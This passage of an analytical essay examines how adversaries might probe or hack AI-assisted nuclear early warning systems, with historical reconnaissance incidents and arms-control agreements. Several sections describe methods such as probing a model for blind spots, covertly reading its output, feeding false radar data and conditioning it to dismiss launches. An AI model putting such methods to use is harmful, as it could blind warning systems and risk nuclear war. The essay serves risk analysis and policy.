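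Hackers could bypass the model by changing what operators see. Israel reportedly did this in September 2007, when its cyber unit disrupted the link between Syria's air defence radars and their operators' screens while aircraft bombed an unfinished reactor. But Fetter and Sankaran stress that a state can't reliably test such an attack in peacetime and that it may work only once. Russian hackers disabled Viasat satellite modems just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's defence still held. None of the more than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated.

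A quieter intrusion, in which a hacker only read the model's output, could make probing far more effective. It would give the adversary perfect feedback, so six launches would be enough to find a single threshold among 64 possible settings. The adversary would have to keep this access secret until the tests ended.

The crudest way to disrupt missile warning is to attack the sensors. On the first day of its war with the United States and Israel in 2026, Iran damaged a large early warning radar in Qatar, part of a package that the US government valued at $1.1 billion when it approved the sale. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports damage to at least one of the radar's three faces and says a small drone can disable such a radar for a long time. According to The Aviationist (2026), ground photographs published in April suggested more damage than satellite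 images had shown, but left it unclear whether the radar still worked. In 2024, Ukraine damaged a Russian early warning radar at Armavir.

An attacker can destroy a warning radar without knowing anything about a model's training data, and it can often check the result in commercial satellite images. But the victim will know at once and watch its satellites closely, so the attacker gives up the surprise that a blind spot is supposed to provide.

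### Waiting for proof

Falcone and colleagues propose a policy change that would remove much of what an attacker could gain by hiding its missiles. The United States now keeps the option of launching under attack, before the first warhead lands. The proposal would replace this with "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, and would cancel it if the warning proved false. If warheads landed, the surviving forces would carry out the order, even if the president was dead or out of contact.

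Under this policy, an attacker would gain little by cutting the president's decision time from ten minutes to three, because the president would no longer have to judge in that time whether the attack was real. Falcone and colleagues also expect operators to face less pressure to trust a machine's assessment.

The proposal offers less protection against an attack that nobody detects. A warning prompts the president to give the delayed order, so if the first sign of attack is an explosion over Washington, the president may never give it. Retaliation would then depend on whoever was next in line and could still reach the submarines.

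Falcone and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness. An adversary might convincingly fake an attack across several warning systems, wait for the president to give the delayed order, and then cut communications so nobody could cancel it. They reply that other means of communication would still work, since no warheads would have fallen. The government could also require a second order before any launch, but then an attacker that struck for real and cut communications might escape retaliation. Under either rule, the forces must launch or hold fire when they hear nothing, and an adversary that knows which they will do can plan around it.

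Waiting also means losing missiles. Falcone and colleagues accept this for the United States because they expect enough weapons to survive, and because an attacker that had emptied many of its own silos would leave fewer targets for the United States to hit. A country with few submarines at sea and most of its missiles in known silos could lose most of its force by waiting. Its leaders would find it hardest to give up launching on warning, although they would also have the most to lose from a blind spot.

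## When does peacetime probing raise the risk of war?

A country that plans to launch its missiles before they are hit has only minutes to decide whether a probe is an attack. Probing such a country is dangerous even if the prober never intends to exploit what it learns. Defenders may mistake a probe for an attack already under way, or recognise it as a probe but think an attack will follow. They may also see so many probes that they dismiss the warning of a real attack.

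### How Home Run looked from the ground

The six aircraft that flew together across the Soviet far north-east on 6–7 May 1956 were reconnaissance versions of the B-47, an American nuclear bomber, so a radar operator could not have told whether they carried cameras or bombs. Soviet commanders also had reason to see reconnaissance as preparation for war, because a German unit had flown almost 500 long-range missions over the Soviet Union just before Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Stalin, who was trying to avoid a war, had not objected to those flights.

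Little evidence suggests that anyone in Moscow mistook the Home Run flights for an attack. According to *Military Overflights over Soviet Union* (2012), an online history, Soviet aircraft tried to intercept the missions only three or four times. Radar coverage of the Arctic was thin, so the defenders may have missed many of the flights, and those they missed could not have caused a false alarm.

The Soviet response to the first U-2 flights, two months later, is better documented. Moscow's protest note identified the intruder as a twin-engine bomber, but it described the flights as a deliberate attempt by "certain circles" in the United States to worsen relations, not as an attack (Soviet Government, 1956). By then several days had passed without any bombs falling, a reassurance that an officer watching the aircraft on radar would not have had.

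President Eisenhower thought overflights of the Soviet Union by military aircraft were too provocative and preferred an unarmed civilian plane, according to a CIA history of the U-2 (1992). When he learned how well the Soviets could track the U-2, he said that if they flew over the United States in the same way, "the reaction would be drastic".

### How repeated probes weaken a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how probing changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose warning officers see a suspicious pattern, such as several unidentified objects heading towards their country. The chance that it is an attack is

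*P* = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*),

where *a* is the chance of an attack that day before anyone sees the pattern, *d* is the chance that an attack would produce the pattern, and *f* is the chance that the pattern appears on a day without an attack.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attack produces the pattern 95 percent of the time. The pattern also appears on one peaceful day in 1,000 without probing, and on one in ten with regular probing. The daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000 in a tense month and one in ten in an acute crisis.

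| | Chance of attack, no probing | Chance of attack, regular probing |
|---|---|---|
| Tense month | 49% | 0.9% |
| Acute crisis | 99% | 51% |

In the tense month, regular probing cuts the chance that the pattern means an attack from about 50 percent to less than 1 percent. Officers who dismiss the pattern are reasoning correctly and will nearly always be right. But an adversary that wanted to attack could use probes to get officers used to dismissing the pattern, then send real missiles in the same pattern.

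The table also shows how a probe can be mistaken for an attack. If the adversary kept probing after a crisis began, a pattern that officers had safely ignored would have about an even chance of being an attack.

Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, and in the spring of 1973 Israel called up some of its reserves for an attack that didn't come. That October, Israeli intelligence mistook the real build-up for another exercise. The earlier false alarms contributed to this mistake, but Israeli analysts also believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles.

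If the probes were real missiles, a second kind of sensor would be little help because both sensors should detect them. The officers would then have to rely on the number of missiles, their direction and the political situation. Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A model trained on years of launches that all turned out to be tests might also learn to rate similar launches as harmless, though no public evidence shows that this has happened.

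### American probes and the fears of 1983

From 1981, the Reagan administration sent aircraft and ships close to Soviet territory more aggressively than earlier administrations had. Some aircraft flew straight at the border and turned away at the last moment, as earlier ferret flights had. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, wrote in 1997 that in the late summer of 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships crossed the North Atlantic towards Soviet waters, using deception to avoid Soviet radars and satellites. The fleet was trying to exploit blind spots in Soviet surveillance, and the Soviets learned that it had succeeded.

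In April 1983, during a large exercise in the North Pacific, US Navy aircraft flew over Zeleny, a small Soviet-held island near Japan. Moscow protested, and Soviet airmen later recalled that their superiors had reprimanded or dismissed officers for failing to stop the intruders.

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin on its way from Alaska to Seoul. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night to watch for a Soviet missile test. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an intelligence aircraft and had not made every effort to identify it.

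They mistook an airliner for a spy plane, not for a nuclear attack. Years of American reconnaissance made that mistake more plausible. The reprimands after April may also have made officers more afraid of letting an intruder escape than of shooting down the wrong aircraft. The evidence for this comes largely from the recollections of people who had reason to justify themselves, though Soviet commanders had punished such failures before. *Military Overflights over Soviet Union* reports that the Soviets sacked a regional commander after an American B-47 crossed Siberia in 1952. It also quotes a defector who said that a British flight in 1953 led to a purge of generals and other officers. Repeated probes can therefore make defenders quicker to shoot, while also making each warning less credible.

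Two months after the airliner was lost, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A 1984 American intelligence estimate judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that judgment and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without knowing it. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that later accounts had greatly exaggerated the danger.

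The effect of the naval and air probes is even harder to isolate. Soviet intelligence began its worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack in May 1981, before the North Atlantic exercise. Soviet leaders also worried about new American missiles in Europe that could reach their territory within minutes. The probes gave them more reason for suspicion, but nobody has shown that the probes caused the war scare.

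### A research rocket taken for a missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Norway's Andøya island to study the northern lights. It climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the president to the military command.

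Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, far from Russia.

Analysts still dispute how close Russia came to a mistake. Some treat the incident as one of the most dangerous of the nuclear age. Sceptics point out that relations were fairly good, that the radars soon showed the rocket heading away from Russia, and that Yeltsin may have dramatised the event while the war in Chechnya was going badly. The incident is firm evidence that a harmless launch can set off a presidential alert, but there is much less evidence that anyone considered retaliating.

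The rocket wasn't a probe, but a state could cause the same kind of alarm by launching a missile designed to look unfamiliar. A model that compared the launch with known missiles might make a false alarm more likely if the nearest match in its data was a submarine missile.

### Drones and fighters over NATO territory

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, some flying deep into the country, and NATO aircraft shot several down. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not targeted Poland, Belarus blamed jamming for sending drones off course, and Donald Trump said it might have been a mistake. On 19 September, Estonia reported that three Russian MiG-31 fighters had spent 12 minutes in its airspace. Russia denied that they had left international airspace.

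The number of drones is the best evidence that the Polish incursion was a test, since so many were unlikely to stray by accident on one night. But Russia was attacking Ukraine at the time, and both sides were jamming navigation signals. No public document shows that Russian commanders ordered a test of NATO's defences. They could still have learned from the incursion by observing which aircraft NATO sent up and how many drones got through.

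Intent became even harder to judge in 2026, because some of the drones were Ukrainian. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia on the night before 11 November. NATO sent up fighters, and people in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia received brief alerts to take shelter. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) described two failed attempts over Lithuania. Such failures could show Russia a weakness in NATO's defences even when Russia had not sent the drone.

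On 27 November, a drone briefly crossed into Latvia from the east. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the military sent an interceptor drone after it, which failed to establish the intruder's origin. A government that treated every such entry as a Russian probe would sometimes blame the wrong country.

Defenders can also wait. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Poland's military authorised shooting down a Russian drone that month, then held fire when it turned back east. Air defence crews can wait because one drone can't destroy a country's ability to respond. Officers who think a nuclear missile is on its way are far less able to wait, so the restraint around Ukraine is only a rough guide to how they would act in a missile alert.

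### How reconnaissance can calm a rivalry

Some probing has made governments less afraid. In the mid-1950s, the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison bombers. More than 30 of the reported sightings came from an air show where the same ten aircraft flew past several times. According to the CIA's history, U-2s photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bisons. The White House was then able to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

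*MAYBE YOU HAD TO BE THERE*, a history from the National Security Agency, also credits the U-2 with settling the dispute over this "bomber gap". Settling it took time, partly because officials could not reveal their source. When the CIA published lower estimates that November, some members of Congress suspected the White House of reducing them to hold down military spending.

These flights calmed American fears by providing a count of Soviet bombers. Finding a gap in a warning system could also reassure a state that had overestimated its rival's defences, but it would probably frighten the rival. Khrushchev reportedly feared that the Americans would start a war sooner once they understood how defenceless the Soviet Union was against air attack.

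Defenders can also discourage probing by showing that they have noticed it. Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights on 10 July 1956, the day the Soviet protest arrived, though he later let them resume. In December 1956, three RB-57D aircraft flew over the Vladivostok area, and the Soviet protest gave the aircraft type and the time of the intrusion to the minute. *Military Overflights over Soviet Union* reports that Eisenhower then ended military overflights of communist countries, with the only later exception during the Cuban missile crisis.

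Soviet silence about one U-2 flight encouraged another. Soviet radars tracked a U-2 on 9 April 1960, but Moscow did not protest. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, later said this was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie". The Soviets shot down the next U-2 on 1 May, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

A protest can also reveal too much. The July 1956 note described the routes of the first two flights over the Soviet Union but left out Moscow and Leningrad. The CIA history says this was because Soviet radars had failed to track the U-2s there. In the CIA's 1956 assessment, however, analysts thought the Soviets had deliberately hidden part of the track towards Moscow. A government that wants to deter probing without helping the prober could protest a flight without describing its route.

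### Would probing count as an attack on a warning system?

Both the United States and Russia have linked attacks on warning systems to nuclear retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include a non-nuclear attack on its warning and attack assessment systems. The 2022 review dropped this example but still said that nuclear weapons should deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

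Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against important state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A warning radar would plausibly qualify. The doctrine also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a large number of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. A massed probe could look like such an attack, at least at first.

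Russia and the United States have both tolerated damage to warning radars. Ukraine hit the Russian radar at Armavir in 2024, and Iran hit the American-built one in Qatar in 2026. Neither attack led to nuclear use, but neither attacker had nuclear weapons. Damage to a radar by a country that could follow it with a nuclear strike would be much more alarming.

Neither government's doctrine mentions probing a model. An ordinary test launch would not fit either doctrine's wording, because it leaves the warning system working and breaks no rule against testing. False radar echoes are a harder case, because they could interfere with the system while they lasted.

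Hacking into the software would be the most dangerous way to probe. Reading the model's output may require the same access as disabling it, so a defender who found an intruder could not easily tell which the intruder planned to do. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned of a related danger, that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

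### Chinese fears about American AI

Chinese military researchers already see American AI as a possible aid to a first strike. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers worry most that AI could help American forces find, track and hit China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate.

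Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing predicted that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". No public evidence shows that American commanders have such a system. Academic papers don't necessarily reflect what Chinese leaders believe, though the volume of this work suggests that the concern is widespread.

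If Beijing noticed American forces testing how China's warning system reacted, it would probably interpret the tests in light of this fear. Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, so American analysts could likewise see unusual Chinese flight tests as part of that work.

### What the agreements cover

Most of the relevant restraints are between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. Several older agreements did not depend on New START, and neither government appears to have withdrawn from them.

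| Agreement | Main commitment | Status | Does it cover probing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war | Tell the other side at once about unidentified objects on warning systems, or signs of interference with them, that could risk nuclear war | Apparently in force | Requires communication, but doesn't ban probing |
| 1988 launch notification agreement | Give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches | Apparently in force | Announces tests, but doesn't limit them |
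| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | Avoid harmful interference with command and control networks, and settle accidental border crossings peacefully | Apparently in force | Could cover jamming or hacking, but not test launches |
| New START | Don't interfere with the satellites used to verify the treaty | Expired February 2026 | No longer applies |

The 1988 agreement makes it less likely that a test will be mistaken for an attack, because it requires notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said it would keep to the agreement when it suspended New START in 2023. The notice doesn't have to include the purpose of a test or what is unusual about the missile. But it lets the defender prepare its sensors, so a state that probes with an announced launch learns less about how the system would handle a surprise launch.

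The 1988 agreement would not have required notice of the Norwegian rocket, which was neither Russian nor American and was not a military missile. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed on a wider scheme that would have included space launches and research rockets, but they never put it into operation. The United States has no similar agreement with China, which carried out its third missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, according to Perry World House.

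The 1989 agreement comes closest to covering an attack on warning software. It defines interference as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems used to control forces, and it applies when those actions could cause injury or damage equipment. An intruder who fed false data into the network might meet that definition, but one who silently copied a model's output probably would not. The negotiators were thinking of soldiers and aircraft operating near each other, so either government could argue about how the text applies to software.

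Commitments on AI address human control over nuclear weapons rather than peacetime probing. A declaration at a military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024 called for human control over actions critical to decisions about nuclear use, but China did not endorse it. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement was not legally binding. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with the United States and Russia voting against it. Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself, but had made no formal commitment to renounce one.

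A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision would have little effect on warning models. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative questions how meaningful human control is when leaders rely on assessments produced by AI. She recommends that every nuclear-armed country carry out regular, independent reviews of how its systems, including those that use AI, could fail. Each government could do this without trusting its rivals.

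An agreement not to tamper with warning software would be easier to write than a ban on probing with missiles. Inspectors could count missile launches, but they could not verify why a government ordered them.
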